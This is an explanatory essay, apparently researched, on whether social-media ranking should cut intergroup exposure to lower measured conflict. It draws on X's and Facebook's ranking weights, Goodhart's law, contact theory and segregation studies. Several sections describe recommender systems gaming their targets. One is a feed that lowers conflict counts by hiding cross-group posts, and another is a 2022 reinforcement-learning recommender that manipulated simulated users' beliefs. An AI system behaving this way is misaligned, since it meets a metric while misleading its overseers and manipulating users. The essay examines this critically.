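# Should AI content curation minimize intergroup exposure to reduce measured conflict?

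## The question and the terms it uses

Social media platforms use software to choose which posts each user sees. In a society divided by religion, ethnicity or party into groups that distrust each other, those choices also determine how much the groups see of one another. A platform could reduce hostile exchanges by showing each group fewer of the other's posts. Whether it should do so depends largely on how people are later affected by losing that contact.

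In a hypothetical city divided by a river, most families on the east bank belong to one community and most on the west bank to another, and there have been riots. A platform popular on both banks counts hostile replies, reports and angry reactions. After a bad summer, its managers set the ranking system (the software that scores the available posts for each user and decides which appear, and in what order) to reduce those counts. The counts fall within days. Most of the quarrels had started under posts from one bank shown to users on the other, and the system, which adjusts to whatever lowers the counts, moved those posts down to where few people scroll. It deleted nothing, and no manager asked for the two communities to see less of each other's posts. The counts could have fallen without anyone becoming kinder.

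### How feed ranking works

X, formerly Twitter, has published the code behind its main feed, so its steps are easy to follow. As X (2026) describes them, the system first gathers candidate posts from two places: recent posts by accounts the user follows, and posts from the rest of the platform that resemble what the user has reacted to before. It drops duplicates, old posts and anything from blocked or muted authors. A model then looks at the user's history and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, muting the author and reporting the post. A weighted sum turns the estimates into one number:

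score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Actions that X wants have positive weights, and actions such as blocking or reporting have negative ones. After some adjustments, such as stopping one author from filling the screen, the system sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list.

X published the weights in August 2026 as part of a larger code release, reported in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Some Slashdot readers doubted that the public code is what X runs, and outsiders have no way to check. Social Media Today, citing Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson's reading of the code, put a like at 0.5 points, a reply at about 5 and a report at −234. Suppose the system is scoring two posts for a woman on the east bank. One is a neighbour's photograph of the market, and the other, from across the river, defends the route of a parade.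 The example below uses X's weights with invented probabilities.

| Predicted action (weight) | Market photograph | Parade post |
|---|---|---|
| Like (0.5) | 10% → 0.05 | 2% → 0.01 |
| Reply (5) | 1% → 0.05 | 6% → 0.30 |
| Report (−234) | 0% → 0 | 0.05% → −0.117 |
| Score | 0.10 | 0.193 |

The parade post ranks first because the arguments under it count as replies. If the predicted chance that the viewer will report it rises from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000, its score drops to 0.076 and the market photograph ranks first instead. Social Media Today notes that this penalty lowers the post only for that viewer. The same post can therefore stay at the top of feeds on its own bank.

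These numbers change. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the code as of early December 2026, Mick put a like at 0.708 and a tap on "not interested" at −55.72, compared with about −43 in August. What X predicts is changing too. In October Elon Musk outlined models that better predict how long people view a post and whether they read to the end, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) found the effect on feeds unclear. Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* that X began to favour such replies in July. That rule doesn't mention groups, but in a city where people mostly follow their own side, it would still reduce the replies they see from the other side.

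Facebook uses much the same sequence. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* describes how Facebook gathers videos that might interest the user, cuts them to about 1,000 with a lightweight model, and uses further models to predict which ones the user will engage with. For the main feed, Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, covers posts from the people, Pages and groups a user has chosen to follow, and its *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* covers suggestions from those the user doesn't follow. Meta also removes posts or ranks them lower if they have drawn negative interactions or if its models predict that they are objectionable under its rules.

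Platforms now use language-model technology both to rank posts and to read them. The ranking model is often a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, but trained to predict a user's reactions instead of words. X adapted its ranking model from Grok-1, an openly released language model, and Meta (2025) told investors that "three giant transformers" run its recommendations for Facebook, Instagram and advertisements. X's code also includes a service that uses such models to sort posts by category, detect spam and enforce the platform's rules. According to Mick, a post labelled as insulting people no longer reaches the main feed of anyone who does not follow its author. Mick also found a rule called "negativity", built but switched off, that would cut the score of some strangers' posts by 70% if they drew more than seven reposts per hundred likes.

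A system can look for conflict by reading a post or by counting the reactions to it. A model that reads the parade post can try to judge whether it is abusive, but a count of reports shows only that people objected, perhaps more because of who wrote the post than because of what it says.

Published code provides limited evidence on these questions. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, says that earlier versions openly showed a preference for Musk's own posts, while any such preference in the newer version is in the trained model. An engineer searching the imagined platform's code for a line that separates the two banks would probably not find one.

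### Exposure, contact and hostility

Arguments about feeds often conflate intergroup exposure, intergroup contact and negative contact. Intergroup exposure means seeing posts by or about members of another group, with or without any exchange. For example, an east-bank user is exposed when she scrolls past a west-bank baker's complaint about the price of flour. Intergroup contact means direct interaction between members of different groups, in person or online. If she asks the baker about his opening hours and he answers, they have had minimal contact. Researchers call contact negative when a participant experiences it as hostile, threatening or unpleasant.

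People can be exposed to hostility about a group without any member of that group being present. A user on the east bank can encounter it when her own cousin posts that everyone over the river is a thief. The imagined platform's system pushed down posts that crossed the river, but the cousin's post went from one east-bank user to another. Most of them liked it or said nothing, so it drew few reports. A feed can therefore lose nearly all posts *by* the other group and still show the worst posts *about* it. Conversely, a platform could hold back the cousin's post and the west bank's insults while leaving the baker in her feed.

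### Quiet and cohesion

A conflict metric is any number that a platform can track as a sign of conflict, such as hostile replies, reports, angry reactions or the dislike people express in a survey. Measured conflict is what the metric records. It can differ from actual hostility, particularly once a system is optimizing to lower the number. In the imagined city, measured conflict fell within days, but feelings formed over decades probably did not change that quickly.

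Even if hostile acts really did become rarer, that would show only one kind of peace. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist and a founder of peace research, distinguished two aspects of peace in 1964. Negative peace is the absence of violence and war, and positive peace is the integration of human society. By 1969 he had moved positive peace closer to social justice, defining it as the absence of "structural violence", the harm that unequal institutions do without direct violence. The earlier sense fits the feed problem more closely. A summer without riots is negative peace, which matters to anyone who has lived through a summer with them. Signs of positive peace would include east-bank firms hiring from the west bank, parents letting their children cross the bridge, and a joint committee being able to agree where to put a new clinic.

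The closest concept to this that researchers measure is social cohesion, which means trust, ties and willingness to cooperate across the groups of a society. It does not require agreement. People on the two banks could argue over the parade route every year and still lend each other ladders. Political scientists similarly distinguish affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of the opposing political camp, from disagreement about policy.

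### The contact hypothesis

The case against keeping groups apart draws on an old idea in social psychology. *Intergroup Contact Theory*, by Müller, Ninković and colleagues, recounts how scholars in the United States disagreed in the 1930s and 1940s about what would happen if Black and white Americans mixed. One warned in 1934 of "suspicion, fear, resentment, disturbance, and at times open conflict". Another wrote in 1946 that isolation let prejudice "grow like a disease". In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport gave the debate its lasting formulation, the contact hypothesis. It holds that contact between members of different groups can reduce prejudice if the setting meets four conditions.

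A hospital ward on the river shows what they ask for.

- **Equal status.** The two groups meet on a level within the situation. Two nurses of the same grade do; a householder and her cleaner do not, whatever their relations outside.
- **Common goals.** Both want the same result, in this case that the patients recover.
- **Cooperation.** They need each other's work to get there, and neither gains by the other's failure.
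- **Support of authorities.** The hospital, the law or local custom backs the arrangement, so that nobody has to apologise at home for getting on with a colleague.

Allport thought that under such conditions people come to see one another as individuals and as members of a shared group, know more about each other, and fear each other less. He also said that contact under bad conditions could backfire, so both sides of the debate about feeds can cite his book. An argument under a post about a parade involves no common goal or cooperation, though it might meet the condition of equal status, since everyone comments in the same way.

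Improving relations across a whole city requires generalization, the spread of a changed attitude from the people met to their group as a whole. A nurse may become close friends with a colleague from the west bank and still think the rest of the west bank is dangerous. Researchers have tested the hypothesis for decades, lately with more randomized experiments, and generalization is one of the harder effects to find.

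### How researchers measure a change of feeling

Many of these studies rely on the feeling thermometer, a survey question in which people rate how warmly they feel toward a group from 0 to 100 degrees, where 50 is neither warm nor cold. American election surveys have used it since the 1960s. It is quick and easy to repeat, but it measures only part of cohesion, since a person may report 60 degrees toward a group and still refuse to rent a flat to one of its members.

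Studies use different questions and scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit, the standard deviation (σ), which is the usual spread of an outcome among people. The effect size is the difference between the average of those who received some treatment, say an altered feed, and the average of those who did not, divided by σ:

effect size = (average with treatment − average without) / σ

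If thermometer answers have a σ of 25 degrees, an effect of 0.08σ is a change of 2 degrees. For a yes-or-no outcome, σ = √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share who answer yes. When half of the people say yes, σ is 0.5, so an effect of 0.08σ moves the share from 50% to roughly 54%. When 10% say yes, σ is 0.3, and the same effect moves the share only to 12.4%.

An effect of 0.08σ is hardly noticeable in one person, but in a city of a million adults split evenly on whether they would accept a neighbour from the other bank, it would mean 40,000 more people saying yes. An average also doesn't show how the change is distributed. Two degrees of extra warmth could mean that everyone warmed by two degrees, or that one person in ten warmed by twenty and the rest didn't change. In a place with a history of riots, a small number of people who become much more hostile may matter more than the average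 change.

### Four positions and two factual questions

People recommend roughly four approaches to curating feeds that hostile groups share. Some would keep the groups apart online, because they think contact there does harm and teaches nobody anything. Others would bring them into contact, where possible under conditions like those Gordon Allport proposed for reducing prejudice. A middle approach would reduce hostility but keep exposure, by ranking abusive posts from either group lower and leaving the groups' other posts in view. It includes bridging-based ranking, which favours posts valued by people who usually disagree, or posts that show curiosity, respect or reasoning. Others argue that low conflict should not be the goal, because groups with a real grievance often have to quarrel to get it heard.

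Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether seeing another group's posts in a feed has the same effect as meeting its members. If it does, even weakly, the imagined platform deprived both communities of something valuable when it demoted those posts. If a feed mostly shows people the other side's angriest members, the loss may be slight, or even a gain. The other question is what separation does over years. Two communities that no longer see each other may calm down, or they may lose the acquaintances and the habit of dealing with one another that they will need in the next dispute. The answers matter less to those who reject low conflict as a goal, since they would object to it even if separation did no harm. For everyone else, a trial of a few weeks would be too short to settle the second question. It would record the fall in hostile replies, which came within days,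 but end long before any loss of trust could show.

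## How a feed rewarded for less conflict could learn to separate groups

A ranking system can bring down a count of hostile replies in two ways, and the arithmetic fits on one line:

hostile incidents = cross-group exposures × share that turn hostile

Each post from one group shown to a member of the other counts as one exposure, and each reaction that the platform's conflict metric records counts as one incident. The number of incidents equals the number of exposures times the share that turn hostile, so halving either one halves the incidents. The system can cut exposures immediately because it decides which posts to show. It can't quickly change the share that turn hostile, which depends mostly on what people in the two groups think of each other.

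Suppose the imagined platform produces 10,000 cross-group exposures a day, of which 2% turn hostile. All the numbers here are invented.

| What happens | Exposures | Share that turn hostile | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| Exchanges become a tenth less hostile | 10,000 | 1.8% | 180 |
| The system drops three quarters of exposures at random | 2,500 | 2% | 50 |
| The system drops the riskiest three quarters | 2,500 | 0.8% | 20 |

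Reducing incidents to 180 might take years of joint football leagues, while reducing them to 50 takes an afternoon. A system that predicts reactions would reduce them further, because it can remove the exposures most likely to go wrong. In this example, the riskiest 7,500 exposures account for 180 of the 200 incidents, and the remaining 2,500 were always mild. Even a careful manager who tracks the rate per exposure instead of the total would see it fall from 2% to 0.8%, and might well conclude that the two banks were getting on better, although nobody had changed.

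The system could infer which bank people live on from whom they follow, without a list, and in a divided city a post shown across the river is more likely to be reported. X weights a report at −234 and a like at 0.5. Suppose the model expects one report per 10,000 views within a bank and ten per 10,000 across the river. A west-bank baker's post with a 20% chance of a like then scores 0.10 − 0.023 = 0.077 on the west bank and 0.10 − 0.234 = −0.134 on the east bank. With enough east-bank readers, the model would learn that hardly anyone reports the baker. But a post that scores below zero gets few readers, so the model may never collect the evidence that would correct it.

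A reward for engagement works against this separation, as the replies under the parade post did. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each of 806 users with the ten latest from accounts those users followed. The algorithm's selections expressed 0.24 standard deviations more animosity toward the political out-group and left readers feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about that group. If a platform added a penalty for conflict to such a feed, the feed would therefore separate groups only where the penalty outweighed the value of the lost replies.

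### A model in which the shortcut backfires

Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, worked out what might happen next if people's opinions respond to the change. In their model each person *i* has a fixed innate opinion *s* between −1 and 1, and an expressed opinion *z* that averages the innate one with the opinions of that person's contacts, each counted by the amount of interaction *w*:

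zᵢ = (sᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzⱼ) / (1 + Σ wᵢⱼ)

A "network administrator", who stands in for the ranking software, then adjusts how much people interact to minimize disagreement, the sum of wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)² over all pairs. People update their opinions, the administrator adjusts again, and the cycle repeats. The administrator can make only limited changes and, as *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026) restates the model, must keep each person's total interaction the same. When the administrator changed 40% of the total weight in real networks from Reddit and Twitter, polarization, which the model defines by the variance of opinions, rose more than fortyfold.

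A small version of the equations shows why. Give everyone on the east bank an innate opinion of 1, everyone on the west bank −1, and each person 2 units of interaction across the river. Expressed opinions settle at 0.2 and −0.2, and disagreement per person is 2 × 0.4² = 0.32. The administrator then moves three quarters of the cross-river interaction to neighbours, and disagreement immediately drops to 0.08. But people who hear less from the other bank drift back toward their innate views, to 0.5 and −0.5, and disagreement rises to 0.50, higher than at the start. Cutting the remaining cross-river interaction by another three quarters lowers disagreement to 0.125. Opinions then drift to 0.8 and −0.8, and disagreement returns to its starting value of 0.32, with the two banks now four times as far apart as they were at the start.

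This is alarming, but much of the alarm depends on the model's assumption that people always move toward those they interact with. If seeing the other side's posts pushes people away instead, showing fewer of them might do good, but the model leaves out that possibility. Its "disagreement" also measures only the gap between opinions, not insults. The way the administrator separated groups does carry over to feeds. Its goal didn't mention groups, but cutting the ties between them was the most efficient way to reach it. Chitra and Musco also found that adding a penalty on the squares of the interaction weights, which discourages concentrating a person's interaction on a few like-minded contacts, largely prevented the echo chambers and raised disagreement by at most 5%.

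A system rewarded for changing the opinions themselves can take a different shortcut. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a recommender trained on simulated users to depolarize them. After a million training episodes, the users' beliefs had clustered around −0.25 and 0.25, with a smaller cluster at zero. The system had met its goal by steering what the users believed, which the author calls manipulation in the title.

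### Goodhart's law

When people turn a measure into a target, it tends to stop tracking what they wanted it to measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, gives the example of early news recommenders, whose designers used clicks on headlines to measure value to the reader. For conflict, the incident formula shows that fewer incidents are decent evidence of less hostility while exposure stays roughly constant. But rewarding a system for fewer incidents gives it an incentive to change exposure, which makes a drop in incidents much weaker evidence.

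Facebook ran into the same law by rewarding more interaction rather than less conflict. In 2018 it began to give more weight to comments and reshares, as signs of "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that in autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a top Facebook official that divisive posts were doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race, while posts about self-care and animals struggled. Comments became a less reliable sign of lively exchange between friends once publishers had a reason to provoke them.

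### What the existing counts miss

In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Jonathan Stray, Ravi Iyer and Helena Puig Larrauri wrote that platforms have mostly judged changes that affect conflict by metrics built for content moderation. Counts of hate speech are a common example, but they miss fear, which Stray and his coauthors think drives much of the violence between groups. A writer can stir up fear just by publishing a series of accurate crime reports.

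Angry reactions show that a reader is annoyed but not with whom. An east-bank user may click the angry face because the council has closed the bridge again. Facebook was unsure how to interpret these clicks. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that the company once weighted reactions, including angry ones, five times as heavily as likes, and that an employee asked whether this would fill the feed with controversy. When users report a post, it is just as unclear what they minded. Facebook has also asked users whether particular posts were "bad for the world". This question comes closer to measuring the harm that matters, and users said yes more often about heavily reshared posts. But in a divided city, users on each bank might say the same about the other bank's flag.

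Separation would lower most of these numbers. If fewer posts cross the river, there will be fewer reports, fewer angry reactions and fewer posts flagged as bad for the world. The hate speech count is harder to lower this way if a model scans the posts, because the east-bank cousin who calls everyone over the river a thief is still posting, and the model can still flag what he writes.

A raw count can also overstate a rise in conflict. Social Media Today reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined almost 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of Congress and found that abuse had tripled after Meta loosened its moderation in January 2025. That same month, Meta stopped limiting the reach of political posts. Some of the extra abuse may come from more people seeing politicians' posts, and the count alone cannot show how much.

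### Facebook turns down politics

The best-documented attempt to make a large feed calmer began in February 2021, when Facebook started showing less political content to a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the United States. *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021) is Meta's public log of the changes. In August 2021 Facebook began testing a ranking for political posts that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares and more on predicted negative feedback. In July 2022 it adopted the lower emphasis on comments and shares worldwide. Meta's public wording was milder than that of an internal document obtained by the *Wall Street Journal* and quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale Is...*, in which staff wrote that they "take away all weight" from predicted comments and shares.

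Angry reactions to political posts, one measure of conflict, fell by more than 50%, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Bullying, inaccurate information and graphic content also fell, while visits to Facebook dropped by only 0.18%. This suggests that a platform can make its feed less angry without much harm to its business.

A fall in angry reactions may not mean that people became less angry, because they also saw less political content. Stepanov and Gupta recommended the change as "an effective way to reduce the amount of political content". According to the *Journal*'s figures, as reported by Social Media Today, politics made up 6% of views around the 2020 election and later less than 3%. If views of political posts halve and angry reactions to them fall by 55%, angry reactions per view fall by only a tenth. The real figures can't be used for this calculation because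 they cover different periods, one of them an election season. Angry reactions per view may have fallen a lot or hardly at all.

Later data show that reactions closely follow visibility. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) collected 7.9 billion reactions to the posts of 40 American news organizations and used reactions as a stand-in for how many people saw a post. Reactions to news fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, though the outlets did not post less, and recovered somewhat after Meta reversed its policy in 2025. Reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as those of sports leagues and shops, rose between 2021 and 2024. A platform would be wrong to treat the same fall in reactions as a sign that its users had become calmer.

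Users do not seem to have noticed much improvement. The share of American Facebook users who thought the platform was bad for politics stayed at about 60%, Techdirt reports. Most users wanted as much political content as they were getting, or more, but complained about divisiveness and misinformation. In late 2021, Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's board had nevertheless ordered staff to demote posts on "sensitive" subjects as far as possible. Views of established news outlets then fell more than views of less trusted ones, and complaints about misinformation rose. By the summer of 2022, according to The Washington Times (2023), Meta had settled for a gentler approach, after an internal analysis found that heavy demotion came at a "high and inefficient cost".

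Facebook showed everyone less of one subject, which is not the same as separating groups. It has published nothing about whether opposing groups saw less of each other as a result.

### A measure to watch or a target to hit

*Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (Stray, 2021) proposes that platforms monitor polarization continuously, for instance with the feeling thermometer. Stray thought they might also have to include such a measure in the objective, the quantity that the ranking system maximizes, because otherwise a system rewarded for engagement can learn to stoke division to get it. In an interview with Hendrix (2021), *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?*, Stray admitted that software that learns to move people's feelings is "kind of a scary thought" and said that platforms should start by measuring, because at present "we're sort of flying blind".

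Two years later, an essay by Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri was more cautious. They accept that every conflict metric is imperfect but think one can still be useful if it is "not used strongly as a model objective". The two positions are closer than they look, because *Designing recommender systems to depolarize* already warns, in the abstract of its published version, that any metric may do harm as a target, and "not strongly" still allows a small weight.

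Much depends on which measure the system uses. If it is a count of incidents, the later caution seems right, because cutting exposure is the easiest way to lower the count at almost any weight. A feeling thermometer is a better candidate, since hiding the west bank does not by itself make an east-bank user feel warmer toward it. But few people answer surveys, and a ranking system has to score millions of posts. In the interview, Stray imagined models that predict how much a given post would polarize a given person. The system would then optimize for predicted feelings, which could drift away from people's actual feelings wherever the predictions were wrong.

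### Measures that separation would not flatter

Surveys conducted off the platform are the obvious choice. The Strengthening Democracy Challenge, a large American test of short online exercises, measured eight outcomes, including distrust, support for political violence and social distance (the reserve or hostility members of one group feel toward another). A city could ask a random sample of residents similar questions, including those who have left the platform.

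Such answers change slowly, though. Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's...*, point out that four large experiments, each lasting about three months, found no statistically significant effect on political attitudes. An internal Facebook study with a larger sample had the same trouble detecting effects on well-being. The researchers recommended asking about specific experiences instead, such as whether a user has seen a certain kind of post. Answers to those questions change faster, but they also change when groups are separated, because an east-bank user who no longer sees the west bank will truthfully report fewer nasty encounters with it. A feed can therefore improve the quick measures by separating the groups, while the measures that resist this shortcut take years to change.

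Measuring friendly contact between groups would partly address this problem. A platform can count the replies between groups that get a civil answer, or the users who follow someone in the other group. Separating the groups would lower both counts. They would make poor targets on their own, since a system could raise them by promoting trivial exchanges such as birthday greetings. They are more useful alongside a count of hostile incidents, because a system that reduces contact between groups to lower that count would also lower the friendly ones.

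A platform could also show a small random sample of cross-group exposures without letting the system filter them. If 100 of the 10,000 daily exposures appear regardless of predicted risk, the sample will include 3,000 that month, and about 60 will turn hostile if the true rate is still 2%. A manager who sees 0.8% everywhere else would then know that the rate fell because the system chose different posts, rather than because users' behavior changed. However, some users will see posts the system would have hidden, so in a tense month the sample should at least exclude anything that breaks the platform's rules.

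### Has any platform done this?

No public evidence shows that a deployed ranking system has learned to separate groups because its operators rewarded it for less conflict. This is still a prediction, based on the arithmetic, a model and the general record of systems that find shortcuts to their targets.

The closest real cases only partly match a feed that learns to separate groups because it is rewarded for less conflict. Giglietto and Marino (2026), in *Beyond the share button*, found that a share on Facebook brought fewer views to posts with intensely partisan audiences, and that this penalty doubled during the emergency measures around the 2020 election. But people at Facebook chose those measures. Milli and colleagues re-sorted tweets by what users said they wanted to see. The result was less angry and less hostile to the other party, and it may also have contained more posts that agreed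 with the reader. This hints that a less hostile feed can also show people more from their own side. However, the re-sorting aimed to satisfy users rather than reduce conflict, and no one used the result as a live feed.

Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri, however, read the research as showing that social media widens the range of news most users see, which would be odd if feeds were already separating groups. Platforms mostly optimized those feeds for engagement, so this is weak evidence about a feed rewarded for less conflict. A platform could test whether such a feed separates groups by raising the penalty on reports for a random half of its users and publishing how many posts from the other group each half saw.

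## The case for keeping groups apart

Suppose a platform ran that trial and found that its calmer feed showed people on each bank less of the other side. Before calling this a fault, some scholars of ethnic war would ask how severe the city's conflict was. They argue that where neighbours have already killed one another, separation can save lives that contact would not. Nearly all of their evidence comes from streets and villages, so the case for separate feeds has to extrapolate from physical separation.

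### Why mixing might be dangerous

The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann argued in *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars* (1996) that "intermingled settlement patterns create real security dilemmas that intensify violence". A security dilemma arises when neither side can protect itself without seeming to threaten the other. Suppose a few east-bank families live on a mostly west-bank street, and news arrives of killings elsewhere. The families' sons start a night patrol. Their neighbours are frightened by the sight of young men with clubs and start their own. Nobody on the street wants a fight, but the families could not hold out for long if one came, so they have a reason to strike first or leave, and the neighbours know it.

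Kaufmann added that atrocities harden ethnic identities, after which few people will listen to appeals from the other side. On this view, an ethnic civil war ends for good only when each group lives in territory it can defend. The argument was about civil wars, and even there, Kaufmann's later article *When All Else Fails* recommended separation only in the most extreme cases.

H. D. Forbes argued in 1997 that contact between groups can itself do harm. *Group Segregation and Urban Violence* (Bhavnani, Donnay and colleagues, 2013) summarizes his argument: conflict regularly occurs alongside a great deal of contact, which fails to undermine prejudice and makes stereotypes and group differences seem more solid. An east-bank shopper who bargains with west-bank traders every week learns something about them, but she may also find more examples of what she already believed.

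Susan Olzak, Suzanne Shanahan and Elizabeth McEneaney studied American race riots between 1960 and 1993 and blamed competition. They argued that when segregation falls, groups that used to have separate streets and jobs begin to compete for the same ones. Bhavnani and colleagues cite their 1996 article for the claim that mixing brought on riots, but Mueller, Rohner and Schönholzer (2019), in *The Peace Dividend of Distance*, cite it for the claim that segregation raises the risk of conflict. Both claims could be right if riots come when a long-segregated city starts to mix. The danger would then lie in the transition, and a city that kept mixing might end up safer than one that separated its groups again.

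### Attackers within reach

Mobs can more easily attack people who live nearby and are outnumbered. In the 2002 riots in Ahmedabad, in western India, violence between Hindus and Muslims was significantly higher in mixed neighbourhoods than in segregated ones, according to a 2008 study by Field and colleagues. Bhavnani and colleagues describe the same pattern in Mumbai ten years earlier, when rioters killed over a thousand Muslims in mostly Hindu localities while several Muslim-majority neighbourhoods remained free of violence.

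Mueller and colleagues estimated how much distance matters, using Northern Ireland's conflict between mainly Catholic nationalists, who wanted to join the Republic of Ireland, and mainly Protestant unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom. They divided the region into its 582 wards, which are small administrative areas, and combined the 1971 census with a record of where each person died and which side was responsible. In their model, armed groups recruit where their own community lives, and their attacks become less effective with distance. Leaving aside wards further off, the deaths that one side suffers in a ward are

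deaths = targets in the ward × (k₀ × attackers based in the ward + k₁ × attackers based in adjoining wards)

k₀ measures how dangerous an attacker is in their home area, and k₁ measures how dangerous they are in a neighboring one. k₀ was about six times k₁ for deaths among Protestants and state forces, and between three and four times k₁ for Catholic deaths. Across all the estimates, the ratio ranged from roughly two to six.

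Deaths averaged 3.14 per ward in the 1970s and 1.25 in the 1980s, a fall of about 1,100 in total. Over the same period people had moved, often away from the most dangerous areas. Mueller and colleagues applied the model they had fitted to the 1970s to the new settlement pattern and estimated that the moves had saved more than 600 lives. They warn that this holds only if the link between settlement patterns and deaths is causal and attackers' reach did not change. It is still the best figure defenders of separation have. But paramilitaries intimidated some Catholic families into leaving mixed and Protestant areas, so part of the estimated saving came from expulsions.

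Living in a uniform ward gave only limited protection, because the adjoining wards together held over five times as many people as the ward. By the model's estimate, more than half of all attacks crossed a ward boundary. A simple score of how evenly Catholics and Protestants shared a ward had no visible relation to deaths there. Distance from the other side's fighters protected people, and a solidly Catholic ward beside a solidly Protestant one had little of it.

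Baghdad is a more disputed example. Civilian deaths in Iraq fell from more than 1,700 in May 2007 to around 500 that December. The United States had just sent some 30,000 more soldiers, a deployment known as the surge, but by then many Sunni and Shia residents of the capital had also fled mixed neighbourhoods. The journalist Patrick Cockburn thought "the killing stopped because there was no one left to kill". Weidmann and Salehyan (2013), in *Violence and Ethnic Segregation*, tested this idea with an agent-based model, which simulates many individuals following simple rules. Using data on Baghdad's violence and ethnic composition, they found that a simple mechanism of attacks followed by flight was consistent with the pattern in the city. They could not determine whether flight or the surge had ended the killing. In the simulation, even a little policing cut violence dramatically if it came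 early, but it quickly lost its effect if it came late.

In *Testing the Surge*, Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro examined 193,264 military incident reports and interviewed seventy officers who had served in Iraq. They concluded that sectarian cleansing can't account for the calm, because they found no sign that the bloodshed had run its course by mid-2007. They credit the extra troops and a Sunni tribal revolt against al-Qaida, and argue that neither would have been enough alone. Their account seems stronger because it rests on records from across the country, while the simulation shows only that flight could have produced Baghdad's pattern.

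A simulation fitted to the war in Afghanistan offers evidence for and against separation. In *Modeling civil violence in Afghanistan* (2012), armed groups were more likely to attack civilians in mixed areas, but minorities who lived concentrated in one place also faced a higher risk.

### A simulated Jerusalem

Bhavnani and colleagues cited some cities where mixed streets were deadlier than segregated ones and others where the opposite was true. In Cape Town, for instance, researchers described a "tolerant multiculturalism" in poor neighbourhoods where the authorities had allocated public housing to Black and Coloured residents together. Bhavnani and colleagues proposed that the outcome depends on the social distance between the groups, and built an agent-based model of Jerusalem to test the idea.

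The agents live in the city's 77 neighbourhoods and belong to one of three groups: secular or moderately Orthodox Jews, ultra-Orthodox Jews, and Palestinians. Israeli security forces are a fourth party. At each step an agent meets someone at random from the immediate surroundings, and the chance that the agent turns violent is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(social distance − threshold) / 0.05))

Social distance and the threshold both run from 0 to 1. The threshold belongs to the individual and averages three things:

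threshold = ((1 − remembered violence) + (1 − discrimination) + policing) / 3

In the model, people turn violent more readily if there has been recent violence near their homes or if their group feels discriminated against, and less readily if police are around. For example, a resident with no memory of violence, a discrimination score of 0.2 and no police nearby (invented values) has a threshold of (1 + 0.8 + 0) / 3 = 0.6. A meeting then turns violent 1.8% of the time at a social distance of 0.4, and half the time at 0.6. If remembered violence rises to 0.3, the threshold drops to 0.5, and the risk at a social distance of 0.4 rises to about 12%.

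In the model, the victim's neighbours remember an attack and police arrive, but both the memory and the policing fade over time. Agents can move to a calmer neighbourhood where enough of their own group live. Where social distance is high, more police can add to the violence, because residents and security forces meet more often and some of those meetings turn violent.

The researchers calibrated the model by adjusting social distance and discrimination until the simulated violence resembled the violence recorded from 2001 to 2009, which ranged from stone-throwing to murder. They treated two periods separately. For 2001–2004, the years of the second Palestinian uprising, the correlation between simulated and actual counts across neighbourhoods was only 0.33. For 2005–2009 it was 0.65, and the model correctly reproduced whether a neighbourhood saw any violence in 64 of 77 cases. The researchers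 then simulated four possible futures for the city 100 times each, using the later period as the baseline.

| Future | What changes | Violent events | Neighbourhoods with violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Israel keeps the whole city and Jewish settlement in the east grows | +6% | +3% |
| Clinton parameters | Palestinian areas pass to Palestinian authority, Jewish areas stay Israeli, and fewer people move between them | −33% | −10% |
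| Palestinian proposal | A stricter line between east and west, with some newer Jewish neighbourhoods dismantled | −42% | −19% |
| Return to the 1967 line | Full partition, with Jewish residents leaving the east | −52% | −32% |

The 6% rise is smaller than the ordinary spread between runs, about 8 percentage points, so it may be no change. The three falls are large and grow with the degree of separation.

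Besides separating the groups, each of the three plans restricts movement and transfers much of East Jerusalem from Israeli to Palestinian authority, which takes Israeli security forces away from Palestinian residents. In the simulation, about one in 1,000 meetings turned violent overall, but about one in ten meetings between Palestinians and those forces did. Clashes between them also made up the largest share of events in the real city in 2005–2009. A good part of the 52% could therefore come from the change in who polices East Jerusalem rather than from separation.

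The model also treats social distance as fixed. Peaceful meetings let memories of violence fade but never make the groups like each other more, so the benefit that Allport expected from contact cannot appear. When Bhavnani and colleagues changed social distance and discrimination by hand, even small changes had large effects. Business as usual reduced violence about as much as the return to the 1967 line when relations were slightly better, and the Clinton plan did not reduce violence at all when they were slightly worse. The researchers call integration promising where social distance is small and favour limiting contact where it is large, but they take no position on whether Jerusalem or any other city should be partitioned.

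### Trouble at the border

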